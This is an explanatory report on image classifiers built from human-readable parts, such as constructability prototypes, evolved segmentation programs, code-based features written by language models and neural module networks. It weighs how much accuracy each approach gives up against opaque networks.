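# Image classifiers built from parts people can understand, and what they cost in accuracy

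## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "suspension bridge". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during automatic training. Engineers can measure how often such a network is right, but they mostly cannot explain how it gets from picture to label, because nobody wrote the steps down. Researchers often try to explain a network's decisions with a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after training that may not match what the model computes. A model that is interpretable by design has a readable structure from before or during training. People might be able to understand such a model if it consisted of small, reusable parts with few connections between them. It is an open question whether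 they could, and whether the model would classify as well as an opaque network.

The input to a classifier is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three brightness values per pixel and so 150,528 numbers in all. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, units in later layers to textures and shapes. The outputs of the last of these layers are the picture's features, f₁ to fₙ. A final step turns them into a score for each class, usually by a weighted sum:

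s = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Every class has its own set of weights w and its own constant b, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The large network that produces the features is called the backbone. Training starts from random weights. It then repeatedly compares the scores with the correct labels for a large collection of pictures and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has 25.6 million weights, according to the list of standard models in *MAPS* (2026), a study of how vision models respond to synthetic scenes.

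### Search and design

In the essay *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint calls this way of making things "search", in which people specify an objective, evaluate many candidates and keep the one that scores best. He contrasts it with design, the method behind bridges, cars and most software, in which engineers develop an artifact and an account of it together. Flint calls the account a "helpful story" if it is both simple and accurate. He considers it accurate if people can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. For example, a programmer can add a row to a database table without knowing which bits change in the computer's memory. Search involves only construction, in which pieces are put together to find out what works. Design alternates between construction and factorization, in which engineers rearrange the result so that a short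 description fits it.

Flint uses the term "abstraction layer" for an artifact with a helpful story. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are also comprehensible artifacts, with "only a limited amount of construction" between the parts and the whole. For example, a driver has a simple and accurate story about the car, the owner's manual gives one about the engine, and the engine's parts have their own. The lowest level is raw machinery that does the work. Flint calls whatever joins the parts at each level "glue". A user can ignore the glue, but anyone who wants to know how the artifact works has to understand it, so the amount of glue must be limited. If a system has a thousand elementary pieces and every assembly has ten parts, an inspector has 111 assemblies to check and never faces more than ten parts at a time. If the system uses the same module wherever it needs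 a particular function, the inspector checks that module only once.

Flint's example of a failure is a neural network that tells cats from dogs. It takes an image and returns a label with a probability, and a programmer can build it into a larger system knowing only that. But nobody can break the network down into crisp subsystems, so it is not a comprehensible artifact. Flint adds that nobody knew how to produce any cat-and-dog classifier by design. He explains the opacity with a kind of counting argument, in which well-factored networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks and ordinary training does not favour them. This is plausible, but Flint offers no measurements to support it, and he doesn't address what happens when training is changed to favour such networks.

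### Two ways of being human-sized

In this report, a module is a part of a model with a describable job and a limited interface to the rest. "Human-sized" means small enough for one person to grasp. This can describe a whole model, or each part of a large model together with that part's connections. The first property is usually called simulatability and the second decomposability, following Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

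A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation from the input and the weights in reasonable time. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. ResNet-50 is far outside that range, since just reading its weights aloud at one per second would take about 296 days nonstop. No family of models is simulatable in every case, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For trees, the answer also depends on whether one counts the whole tree or only the path a single case takes through it, which may be short even when the tree is enormous.

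Decomposability requires that every input, weight and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. According to *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), the parts of a neural network can be single neurons, whole layers or blocks of layers. The choice matters because a block may have a clear function even if nobody understands how it works inside. There is no standard test for decomposability or simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. This is workable for a formula, but a classifier with thousands of parts would need some way of choosing which parts to ask about.

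People also disagree about how much help the reader may have. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires that a person understand every part of a decomposable model "without the need for additional tools". Flint's standard in *Search versus design* is looser. He notes that a screwdriver needs no explanation, while a 3D printer is easy enough to understand with a good manual. He therefore accepts complex models if the builders produce the model and manual together, and the manual describes how the model really works and makes it easy to grasp. He is arguing against Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who favours models simple enough to understand at sight and holds that they need not be less accurate. Flint's standard seems more realistic for a classifier with a thousand categories, but it relies heavily on the manual.

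It is hard to describe what each part of an ordinary network does, and one suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. For instance, two units can hold three features if the features correspond to three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which the next layer can set to zero. When two are active at that strength, each reads ½. When all three are, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together, which is true of most things that photographs can show. It makes units harder for people to understand because they become polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic unit responds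 to one recognisable thing. It also lets a network represent more features with the same number of units, which is one reason to suspect that a readable network would need more units to perform as well.

### When the manual describes a different machine

Faithfulness is how closely a description of a model matches the computation the model performs. A description can be clear and persuasive without being faithful. Lipton warns that tuning explanations until people are satisfied may produce, deliberately or not, plausible but misleading ones. He compares these to admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" disguised racial or gender discrimination.

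A subtler case comes from Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, who trained networks so that a small decision tree could stand in for them. They call the method tree regularisation. Training normally minimises prediction error. Wu and colleagues added a penalty, so that it minimised

λ·Ω(W) + total prediction error

where W is the set of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find Ω they fitted a decision tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions and counted how many questions an average case had to pass through. That count does not change smoothly with the weights, so training cannot use it directly; a second, small network learned to estimate it and supplied the missing gradient. A larger λ gave shorter trees.

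The method worked by its own measure. On a synthetic task, the networks reached an AUC near 0.9 with trees of about ten questions on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Networks with the usual penalties on large weights needed trees of more than 25 questions to reach the same AUC. On hospital records of patients with sepsis, a clinical expert found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions were about breathing. The tree for death in hospital assigned high risk to some young patients with no organ failure, which prompted hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

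Wu and colleagues report that the tree and the network make the same prediction in about 85–90% of test cases, ranging by task from 81% for death in hospital to 93%, and they call the trees faithful on that basis. Flint objects in *Search versus design* that the penalty shapes only the network's outputs, so nothing makes its internal workings resemble a tree. In the remaining 10–15% of cases, where one would most like to know what the network is doing, the tree gets the network's prediction wrong. High agreement is also easy to reach when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a network predicts "no" for nine patients in ten, a tree that always answers "no" matches it 90% of the time.

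Even perfect agreement on the test cases would not show that a tree works the way the network does, since two programs can reach identical answers by different routes and then differ on new inputs. A doctor can still learn something from the trees about whether predictions track sensible measurements, and Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, improved the fit by allowing separate trees for separate, predefined contexts. But such a tree describes only the network's outputs, and it does not yet do even that for images, because Wu and colleagues left inputs like pixels, which mean little one at a time, to future work.

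### What counts as transparent

Builders of readable classifiers have aimed at different things under the one word "transparent":

- A readable final decision: the step from features to class is short enough to follow, while the backbone may stay opaque.
- Units with a meaning: each unit, or each of a chosen set, responds to one recognisable thing, and its name covers what it carries.
- Connections few enough to trace: most weights are exactly zero, so that a person can follow a result back through the few units behind it.
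- A principled architecture: the designers derived each layer's operation from a stated objective, or confined it to a known form, so that the purpose of the layer is clear even if the learned weights are not.
- Construction in reviewable steps: people assemble or enlarge the model in increments and check each one before the next.

A model can have any of these properties without the others. A network with very few connections may still connect units that nobody can name, and a final decision based on ten named features is no clearer than the features themselves.

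AI safety researchers have proposed what they call inherently interpretable architectures. They want separate modules for separate functions, and computation in a form that people can read directly, such as a graph, without an intelligent translator. The most demanding part of the proposal is its method. Researchers start with a small system that they definitely understand, enlarge it a little, predict what the larger one will learn and how quickly, and then train it to check the prediction. This is a harder test of understanding than explaining the system after training. If the prediction fails, they return to the theory. The researchers present the proposal as an aspiration and expect practical obstacles.

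### What counts as no loss

Most of the accuracy figures come from two collections of photographs, ImageNet-1k and CUB-200. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 categories and a validation set of 50,000 pictures. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of those pictures for which the highest-scoring category matches the label. CUB-200 has 200 species of bird and 5,794 test pictures. It suits research on readable parts because bird species differ in features that have names, such as the shape of a bill or the colour of a wing. But its test set is so small that, at 85% accuracy, the sampling error is nearly one percentage point either way, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

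The highest ImageNet accuracy on public leaderboards is 91.0%, achieved by CoCa, a network with 2.1 billion weights. Its entry dates from May 2022, and it ranks first on both OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* and the 21 May version of Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). Both compile results reported elsewhere, and Codesota does not mark the figure as verified.

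CoCa's record of 91.0% on ImageNet has stood for four years, which in such a fast-moving field suggests a problem with the benchmark. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set with trained annotators and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the pictures show objects from more than one category and that 3.8% show none from any. If that is right, a perfect classifier would score at most about 88% on the original labels. CoCa must therefore have matched wrong labels on at least 3% of the pictures, presumably because the training labels have similar faults. A readable model that trails by a point or two on ImageNet may be worse at recognising objects, or only worse at reproducing the label errors.

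The accuracy gap between a readable and an opaque model also depends on what the comparison holds fixed, most obviously the training data. On the OpenCodePapers list, a network called CAFormer-B36 scores 86.4% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 88.1% when first trained on a larger collection, with the same 99 million weights and the same image size. A readable model trained on ImageNet-1k alone could therefore score 1.7 points below an opaque model solely because of the difference in training data.

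Comparing models with the same number of weights is less informative than it sounds, because a network with far fewer weights can be much more accurate. *MAPS* reports 56.5% accuracy for AlexNet, the network that started the current era in 2012, with 61.1 million weights, and 77.7% for EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million. A readable model of middling accuracy can therefore look very good or very bad depending on which opaque model it is compared with.

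Holding the backbone fixed isolates the accuracy lost by making the final step readable, and that loss can be small. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet by linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only a weighted sum of its features. A final step this simple can therefore come within two points of the record, though nobody has named the features it sums. Such a result does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by making the backbone readable too.

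Accuracy tables leave out the compute used in training. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, tree regularisation raised the time of a training pass from 2,116 to 3,977 seconds when the second network also had to be trained. That happened only once in 25 passes, so the average rose to 2,191 seconds. Other methods may have no such shortcut, and a readable model that needs many times the compute to reach the same accuracy is worse in that respect.

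Two models with similar scores on the validation set can perform differently on images from other sources. Several test sets derived from ImageNet measure this using newly collected photographs, drawings or artificially degraded images. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's annotation errors carry over into these sets, so small gaps in accuracy on them should be treated with the same caution.

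## Alexplainable and Kartezio: image recognisers assembled from small readable parts

The most literal way to make a classifier out of readable parts is to list the parts and then build them one at a time. In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon, of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, proposed this in a post titled *Constructability*. Under constructability, people and AI systems build a model out of ordinary program code, or out of code combined with very small neural networks. They improve it through pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that other programmers can read and test before accepting, whereas nobody reviews the changes to the weights in ordinary training.

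Segerie and Gédéon concede that people have never solved ImageNet without deep learning, which trains many-layered networks. They think this may be because people write code slowly, and they expect language models to write it much faster. As evidence that a program can improve a lot without becoming huge, they cite the chess engine Stockfish, which didn't use deep learning before 2020. Its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. They also estimate that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of macOS.

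The chess example is weaker than it looks because a chess program receives the position as named pieces on named squares, whereas an image classifier receives brightness values and does most of its work turning them into things with names. Reading 100 million lines of code at one per second without a break would take more than three years, so such a program could be human-sized only in the sense that each part is small enough for a person to understand. Segerie and Gédéon call their argument armchair reasoning. Their main uncertainty is whether general, human-like performance requires densely connected networks, and they built a small prototype to start finding out.

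### A flower detector in six pieces

They called the project Alexplainable, after AlexNet, the network from 2012. The process they had in mind has four steps:

1. A language model drafts an ontology, here meaning a graph of the visible features that make up each category. Segerie and Gédéon gave the language model Claude a graph to start from and had it revise the graph for one training image after another. In one result, a construction company's details and safety warnings together make up "signs posted", which in turn helps to identify a temporary fence.
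2. A tool called Segment Anything cuts the images into regions, and someone sorts the regions by feature. Segerie and Gédéon wanted language models to do the sorting, but the models proved too unreliable, so they did it by hand.
3. The builders train a small convolutional network for each feature at the bottom of the graph. Such a network slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so that it can find a petal anywhere. Each higher feature gets an even smaller network, whose only inputs are the outputs of the networks below it.
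4. An automatic loop produces visualisations of the trained networks and proposes corrections as pull requests. Segerie and Gédéon report no results from this step.

They tried the process on one ImageNet category, which consists mostly of daisies. A flower head consists of petals and a disk, the round centre. The flower consists of a flower head, a leaf and a stem.

| Module | Input | Weights | Accuracy |
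|---|---|---|---|
| Petal | image | 960 | about 90% |
| Disk | image | 960 | about 90% |
| Flower head | petal and disk outputs | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | image | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | image | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole flower | flower head, leaf and stem outputs | 25 | 76% |

The 76% comes from a test in which half the pictures were from the category, so guessing would score 50%. Segerie and Gédéon also trained one ordinary network with three layers and fewer than 1,000 weights, and it scored 92%. The modular version therefore made three times as many mistakes. It also had about four times as many weights (3,890) and needed hand-sorted examples of parts, including 2,000 petals and 300 disks, whereas an ordinary network needs only pictures labelled by whether they show the flower. They report one figure for each model, without the number of test pictures or the variation between training runs,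 but a gap of 16 points is probably too large to be chance.

Even 92% is low for a yes-or-no question, given that CoCa reaches 91.0% when choosing among 1,000 categories. If the flower detector were wrong on 24% of flowers and 24% of non-flowers, then on ImageNet's whole validation set it would find 38 of its category's 50 pictures and also flag about 12,000 of the other 49,950. A complete classifier should remove many of these false alarms by comparing the scores of all the categories, but it would need 999 more detectors.

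The graph of features might not stay readable at that size either. Segerie and Gédéon found that it grew linearly with the number of images. ImageNet-1k has about 1.28 million training images, so a graph that gained one feature per image would have more than a million. They suggest that Claude could periodically reorganise the graph and keep only what matters, which would be factorization in Flint's sense. The whole approach seems to depend on this step, but they did not test it.

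Encouragingly, Segerie and Gédéon could replace the petal network with another one, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, with no noticeable drop in accuracy. In an ordinary network, a unit from one training run would be useless in another, because the units around it would have been trained to work with a different one. The part networks were also trained only on features cut out against a black background, yet some of them could find the features in whole pictures fairly well. Others had trouble. In one published example, the petal detector responds correctly but the disk detector doesn't. Segerie and Gédéon propose patching the disk detector with another pull request. Being able to tell which part was at fault is a real advantage, but they don't report how much accuracy such patches recover.

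Each of the bottom networks remains opaque, since a person could read all 960 of its weights without learning what they do. Segerie and Gédéon planned to convert the layers that join the features into plain code and leave only the feature detectors as networks, according to *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, their funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund. They had also found that taking the maximum or the average of a detector's responses across an image, two common ways to summarise them, did not produce features that combined well. They did not yet know what the layer they used instead computed.

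### How errors compound

If a classifier is right only when all its parts are right, and the parts make mistakes independently, its accuracy is the product of theirs. This gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% for the flower head and 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 69% for the whole flower. The prototype did better, at 85% and 76%. It can do so because the joining network can learn how much weight to give each input, and an obvious ring of petals can make up for a missed disk. Accuracy still fell at each level, from 90% to 85% to 76%. Some of that drop may come from a change of test, since the part networks trained on cut-out segments and the final figure is for whole pictures.

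Under this rule, the accuracy of the whole falls quickly as parts are added. If ten parts must all be right, the whole is right 35% of the time when each part is 90% accurate, and 90% of the time when each is 99% accurate. If a hundred parts must all be right, 99% accuracy in each makes the whole right only 37% of the time. Each part would need to be about 99.9% accurate to bring the whole back to 90%.

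But errors can also cancel. If three independent detectors look for the same thing and each is 90% accurate, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. So accuracy depends heavily on whether a higher module needs all of its inputs to be right or only most of them. Real detectors aren't independent, since a blurred or badly lit picture tends to make them all fail at once.

A joining network that compensates for bad inputs can also hide the fact that a part is mislabelled. On the Manifund page, Gédéon reports that even a one-layer network could adapt to a part that had "learned the wrong task", and that this had happened in the prototype before they corrected it. For example, if the petal network actually responds to anything white, the flower-head network can learn to use whiteness, and the whole may still score well even though the label "petal" is false. The description of a modular network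 can then be unfaithful in the same way as the stand-in trees of Wu and colleagues. The petal swap is some evidence against this, because two networks that can replace each other must compute something similar, but both could have learned the same shortcut from similar training data. Ruling this out would require testing every module separately.

### Objections and replies

A supporter on Manifund who writes as Loppukilpailija thought the project would most likely fail and considered systems written entirely in plain code impractical for the kinds of AI that cause most concern. Loppukilpailija preferred to start from the top, replacing one big model with several somewhat smaller ones while keeping most of the performance, and argued that a plain-code petal detector is relatively easy to build but doesn't help if nobody can break up the big system. Gédéon agreed that the first divisions would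 probably lose the most accuracy, but worried that a combination of large opaque parts could fail badly without precise review. She thought a readable layer joining the parts might help, and presented this as something to test. If the code requires a disk surrounded by petals, the system should perform well only if each part does its job.

One commenter on *Constructability* pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Excluding all such tricks means excluding all bugs, which might be feasible only under strict rules about what code is allowed. The objection applies mainly when the reviewer distrusts the code's author, but the contest also shows that readable code can mislead a careful reader. Another commenter wanted a built-in preference for reusing shared building blocks. Segerie and Gédéon agreed, and suggested that the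 more often a program uses a block, the more people might trust it.

With the funding, they would have spent one to two months rebuilding the recognition of about five randomly chosen ImageNet categories. Loppukilpailija offered a contribution, but Manifund lists the project as not funded, with $0 raised. The only evidence for this version of the idea therefore comes from one flower.

### Kartezio: evolving the assembly of known parts

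Segerie and Gédéon had to train their parts from scratch. In *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation*, Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) instead started with parts that engineers already understood and automated only the assembly. Their system, Kartezio, segments microscope images, which means it outlines the cells and tumours in an image instead of giving the image a single label.

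Kartezio represents a program as a list of whole numbers. Each group of numbers describes one step: which of 42 standard image-processing functions to apply, which earlier steps supply the input, and what settings to use. The functions include subtracting one image from another, blurring, finding edges, and thickening or thinning shapes. A program has at most 30 of these steps, and any that don't feed into the result are left out. The user chooses fixed steps to run before and after them, such as converting colours beforehand and separating touching cells afterwards.

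The search begins with random programs and keeps the one whose outlines best match a few hand-drawn ones. It then makes five randomly altered copies, keeps the best again and repeats this 20,000 times, trying about 100,000 programs in all. In Flint's terms this is still search, but it only rearranges pieces that already have simple, accurate explanations, so the result is much easier to explain than a network found by adjusting weights.

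The best program for outlining tumours in tissue from melanoma patients uses eight operations. The laboratory stained the samples so that melanoma cells appear orange and certain immune cells purple. The program first subtracts the image's hue from its saturation, which removes the immune cells. It blurs the result, finds the edges and picks out small dark objects. Separately, it marks the area of interest by brightness. Then it keeps only what both maps contain, fills the holes and smooths the outline. Anyone who knows these operations can check the picture after each one, so the program is close to simulatable if the reader accepts the operations as elementary.

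Cortacero and colleagues measured overlap, which is the area inside both the program's outline and the pathologist's, divided by the area inside either. On 12 test images, this program scored 0.89, and the average over 100 separate searches was 0.85. A combination of all 100 programs scored 0.90, which is 0.01 more than the best single program, but a reader would have to check all 100.

The comparison between Kartezio and deep networks used pictures of cultured neurons, 89 for training and 11 for testing. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more outlines overlap the hand-drawn ones by at least half. Kartezio's best program scored 0.89, and Cellpose, a deep network built for this purpose, scored 0.91. Kartezio's average score matched those of two other networks, Mask R-CNN after six training images and StarDist after three, although both networks had trained on all 89. The 0.89 somewhat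 overstates Kartezio's accuracy because it is the best result from 35 or more runs, picked by its score on the test images. The averages are more convincing. Going from 30 to 80 training images made no perceptible difference to Kartezio. Its programs have at most 30 standard steps, so they need little data but can learn only a limited amount from more.

On melanoma nuclei, Cortacero and colleagues trained Kartezio on 12 images and tested it on ten. In all six configurations they tried, it clearly beat a general-purpose version of Cellpose, which scored 0.605. One successful program used only four functions before the final separation step and took a hundredth of a second per image on a laptop. But Kartezio had trained on images from the same group of patients as the test images, while this version of Cellpose is meant for cells of all kinds. The result therefore mostly shows the value of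 specialising. *Defining the boundaries* (2023), a review of methods for identifying cells, describes Kartezio's performance as comparable to that of deep networks. Wilson (2025), one of Kartezio's creators, reports in *Methods in Exploration and Interpretability for Automating Discovery* that it won the 2024 gold award in a contest for evolved results that compete with human performance.

Kartezio comes much closer to the accuracy of opaque models than the flower detector does. I think this is because its task is easier to write down as rules, not because its programs are evolved. Staining gives colours a fixed meaning before the program sees the picture, so orange is already strong evidence of a melanoma cell. Each program handles only one kind of image, in which the objects look much alike, and nearby brightness and colour are usually enough to find their edges. A daisy on ImageNet can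 be close or far away, seen from the side or half hidden, and no simple rule about colour separates it from a fried egg.

Cortacero and colleagues also tried a simple classification task, finding immune cells in contact with their targets. After Kartezio had outlined the cells, a standard statistical method sorted them into the two types by their size and the brightness of three stains. It was right for 92.2% of 153 cells. The whole procedure, including deciding whether two cells were touching, was right for 75.4% of 52 contacts. Errors compound here too, because both cells in a contact must be classified correctly, and 0.922 × 0.922 is only 85%. Cortacero and colleagues also warn that programs with more steps, or more functions to choose from, may be harder to understand than their examples.

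### Classifiers that language models write as code

Evolution works much less well when it starts from raw pixels with no library of vision functions. In an experiment published in the conference volume Evo* 2025, researchers evolved small programs to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images in ten classes. The best programs reached about 50% accuracy, which the researchers describe as an improvement of 25% on the programs they started from.

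Language models can write new functions for the task at hand, which is closer to what Segerie and Gédéon wanted. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write features as short Python functions that each take an image and return a number. Decision trees then classify the image by comparing these numbers with thresholds. The resulting classifier, called a LeaPR model, makes its predictions without a neural network.

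Poesia and Sampaio tried two ways of getting useful features. In F2, the language model proposes new features based on how much earlier ones contributed to the predictions. D-ID3 grows a decision tree one split at a time. The algorithm finds the branch that accounts for the most mistakes and prompts the language model for a feature that would separate the classes getting mixed up there. For a branch that mixed up 5s and 8s, GPT-5 mini wrote 30 lines of code to count the loose ends of the pen strokes, because an 8 is made of closed loops and a 5 isn't. Each method could produce up to 1,000 features, which were then used to train a random forest, a set of 500 trees whose predictions are combined. Poesia and Sampaio also tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing in the same format.

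| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (neural network) | 98.80% | 90.94% |
| ResNet-50 (neural network) | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| LeaPR, D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.60% | 88.29% |
| LeaPR, D-ID3 with GPT-4o mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |
| LeaPR, F2 with GPT-5 mini | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| LeaPR, F2 with GPT-4o mini | 89.26% | 80.26% |

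The best LeaPR model is within about 2.5 points of the best network on both collections. But a random forest using only raw pixels does nearly as well, and it beats the other three LeaPR models on both. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the written features to the raw pixels gains 0.22 points, which is within the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 images. These results therefore give little evidence about whether written features could replace a backbone on photographs, where each picture has 150,528 numbers instead of 784. Poesia and Sampaio call the two collections "sanity checks".

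The language models were also at a disadvantage because they were given only the names of the classes, not the images. With D-ID3, switching the model that wrote the code from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini halved the error rate on MNIST, from 6.3% to 3.1%. This gives some support to Segerie and Gédéon's bet on better coding models, and models have improved considerably since.

The parts of a LeaPR model are much easier to read than the whole. A person can read the 30 lines of a function that counts loose ends and check whether it does what its description claims, which nobody can do for a 960-weight petal network. But nobody can follow the 500 trees that combine these functions, each up to 50 levels deep. Although LeaPR models are interpretable by design, Poesia and Sampaio needed a post-hoc explanation to find out which features mattered for a prediction. They used SHAP, a standard technique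 that divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it.

A LeaPR model was trained to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background usually indicates the type of bird. In a validation set, it correctly classified all the land birds shown on land but only 84% of those shown on water. For one misclassified bird, the descriptions of two of the three most influential features mentioned vegetation. An opaque network can also make this mistake, but its features don't come with descriptions that reveal it.

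Poesia and Sampaio consider LeaPR's lack of a hierarchy an important obstacle to harder tasks. Every LeaPR feature is computed directly from the pixels, so none can use another's result. The flower detector does have a hierarchy, in which it uses detected petals to find flower heads, and in principle a thousand flower categories could share one petal module. A LeaPR model with a thousand features may solve the same subproblem many times, and a reader would have to check each solution.

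Other recent work gives the language model an easier input or a different job. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) uses a coding model to write classifiers one rule at a time. These were competitive with the best rule-learning methods on tables of data and beat them by wide margins on text. Both inputs are easier than images because their columns and words already mean something to a reader. The programs in *DiSciPLE* (2025) work on images and outperformed neural networks at estimating population density from satellite pictures, but they rely on large segmentation networks to turn pixels into named things, so that step stays opaque.

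In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), language models answer questions about an image by writing a Python program that does the visual work. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, reached 43.0% accuracy this way, compared with 12.9% when it reasoned only in words. But the model writes a new program for each question, so a person checking its answers would have to read every program.

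## Neural module networks: reusable parts for answering questions about images

Years before language models could write code, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) described a system that assembles a separate program for each question, in the form of a new neural network built from small trained ones. The task is visual question answering, which means picking an answer to a question about an image from a fixed list. This is still classification, but the wording of the question indicates some of the steps needed to answer it. "What colour is the cat?" and "Where is the cat?" both require finding the cat, so they can share a cat-finding module.

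### From a question to a network

Most of the modules exchange attention maps. An attention map is a grid laid over the image with one number per cell, high in the cells that matter and low elsewhere. There are five types of module:

- Attend takes the image and produces a map, for example of everything red.
- Re-attend turns one map into another, for example by moving the high values upwards for "above".
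- Combine merges two maps, for example by keeping only their overlap.
- Classify takes the image and a map and returns a label, such as a colour.
- Measure takes only a map and returns an answer such as "yes" or a number.

Each type of module has many versions with their own weights, such as attend[red] and attend[dog]. Later descriptions, such as the *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017), use the name "find" for attend and "describe" for classify.

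Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A standard grammar parser analyses the sentence, and fixed rules turn the result into a layout:

measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

Suppose the image shows a red square with a green circle below it. Attend[red] highlights the square and attend[circle] highlights the circle. Re-attend[above] moves the second highlight to the area above the circle. Combine[and] keeps the cells that are high in both maps, which are the square's cells. Measure[is] returns "yes" because the resulting map isn't empty. A person can look at every map.

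All the modules learn together from images, questions and final answers, and attend[red] gets no separate training on examples of red things. Andreas and colleagues stress that the names are only a convenience. The attend[red] module should become a detector of red because the network uses the same weights for every question that mentions red.

Andreas and colleagues tested the system on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes. Eight modules in 164 arrangements covered the training questions. The system answered 90.6% of questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers left the longest questions out of training, the system still answered 89.7% of them correctly, so the modules also worked in arrangements they had not been trained in.

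Questions about photographs were much harder. Those in VQA, a large collection about everyday photographs, required 1,995 modules, and the modules alone scored 42.7%. A network given only the question scored 48.8%, because the answers to people's questions are often predictable (a bear is usually brown). The full system averaged the modules' predictions with those of a question-only network and scored 54.8%, a point higher than an opaque competing system. However, the question-only network is also opaque, and its predictions can override those of the modules.

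In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) replaced the parser with a network that learned to write layouts, at first by imitating expert ones. They also made the word an input to the find module, so one set of weights could find both dogs and red things. This reduced the number of module types to 12.

### Transparency by Design

The main test for these systems was CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with 700,000 training questions. The original module networks did poorly on it. Another group raised the accuracy of module networks to 96.9%, but its modules passed one another large blocks of features that nobody could read. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) kept that group's list of operations and redesigned the modules so that most could pass on only an attention map. The table compares the redesigned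 model with earlier module networks and with FiLM and MAC, two opaque networks of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|
| Original neural module networks | 72.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 88.8% |
| People | 92.6% |
| Modules that pass on features | 96.9% |
| FiLM | 97.6% |
| MAC | 98.9% |
| Transparency by Design | 99.1% |

The model leads MAC by only 0.2 points, and Mascharka and colleagues trained its modules with the correct program for every question, which FiLM and MAC don't need. Still, its readable maps did not keep it from matching MAC's accuracy on this test.

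The maps also helped Mascharka and colleagues improve the model. They noticed faint highlights on the background and added a penalty to remove them. They also saw that a 14 by 14 grid blurred neighbouring objects together, so they switched to 28 by 28. To measure the effect on the maps, they checked how often the centre of a highlighted area fell on a correct object. Precision, the share of highlights that were right, rose from 0.41 to 0.98, and recall, the share of correct objects that were highlighted, rose from 0.86 to 0.99. The penalty alone lowered the model's accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%, and the finer grid then raised it to 99.1%.

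Much of the model remains opaque, starting with its features, which come from ResNet-101, a large backbone. The modules that take the overlap or union of two maps are fully readable because they keep the smaller or larger number in each cell. But each module that finds a property has about 295,000 weights, roughly 300 times as many as the petal detector in Alexplainable. The modules that identify a colour, count objects or compare two properties return 128 numbers per cell instead of a map. A person can therefore see that the model found the right objects, but not how it counted them.

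A variant of CLEVR tests new combinations of shape and colour. In the training scenes, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test scenes, the two sets of colours are swapped. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%, only slightly above the 73.7% for modules that pass on features. Mascharka and colleagues found that the model still recognised colours well but identified only 22% of shapes correctly in the new combinations, down from 90%. The "cube" module had learned to find cubes in familiar colours. Its maps looked right on ordinary test scenes, but a map of a scene with a cyan cube made the problem obvious.

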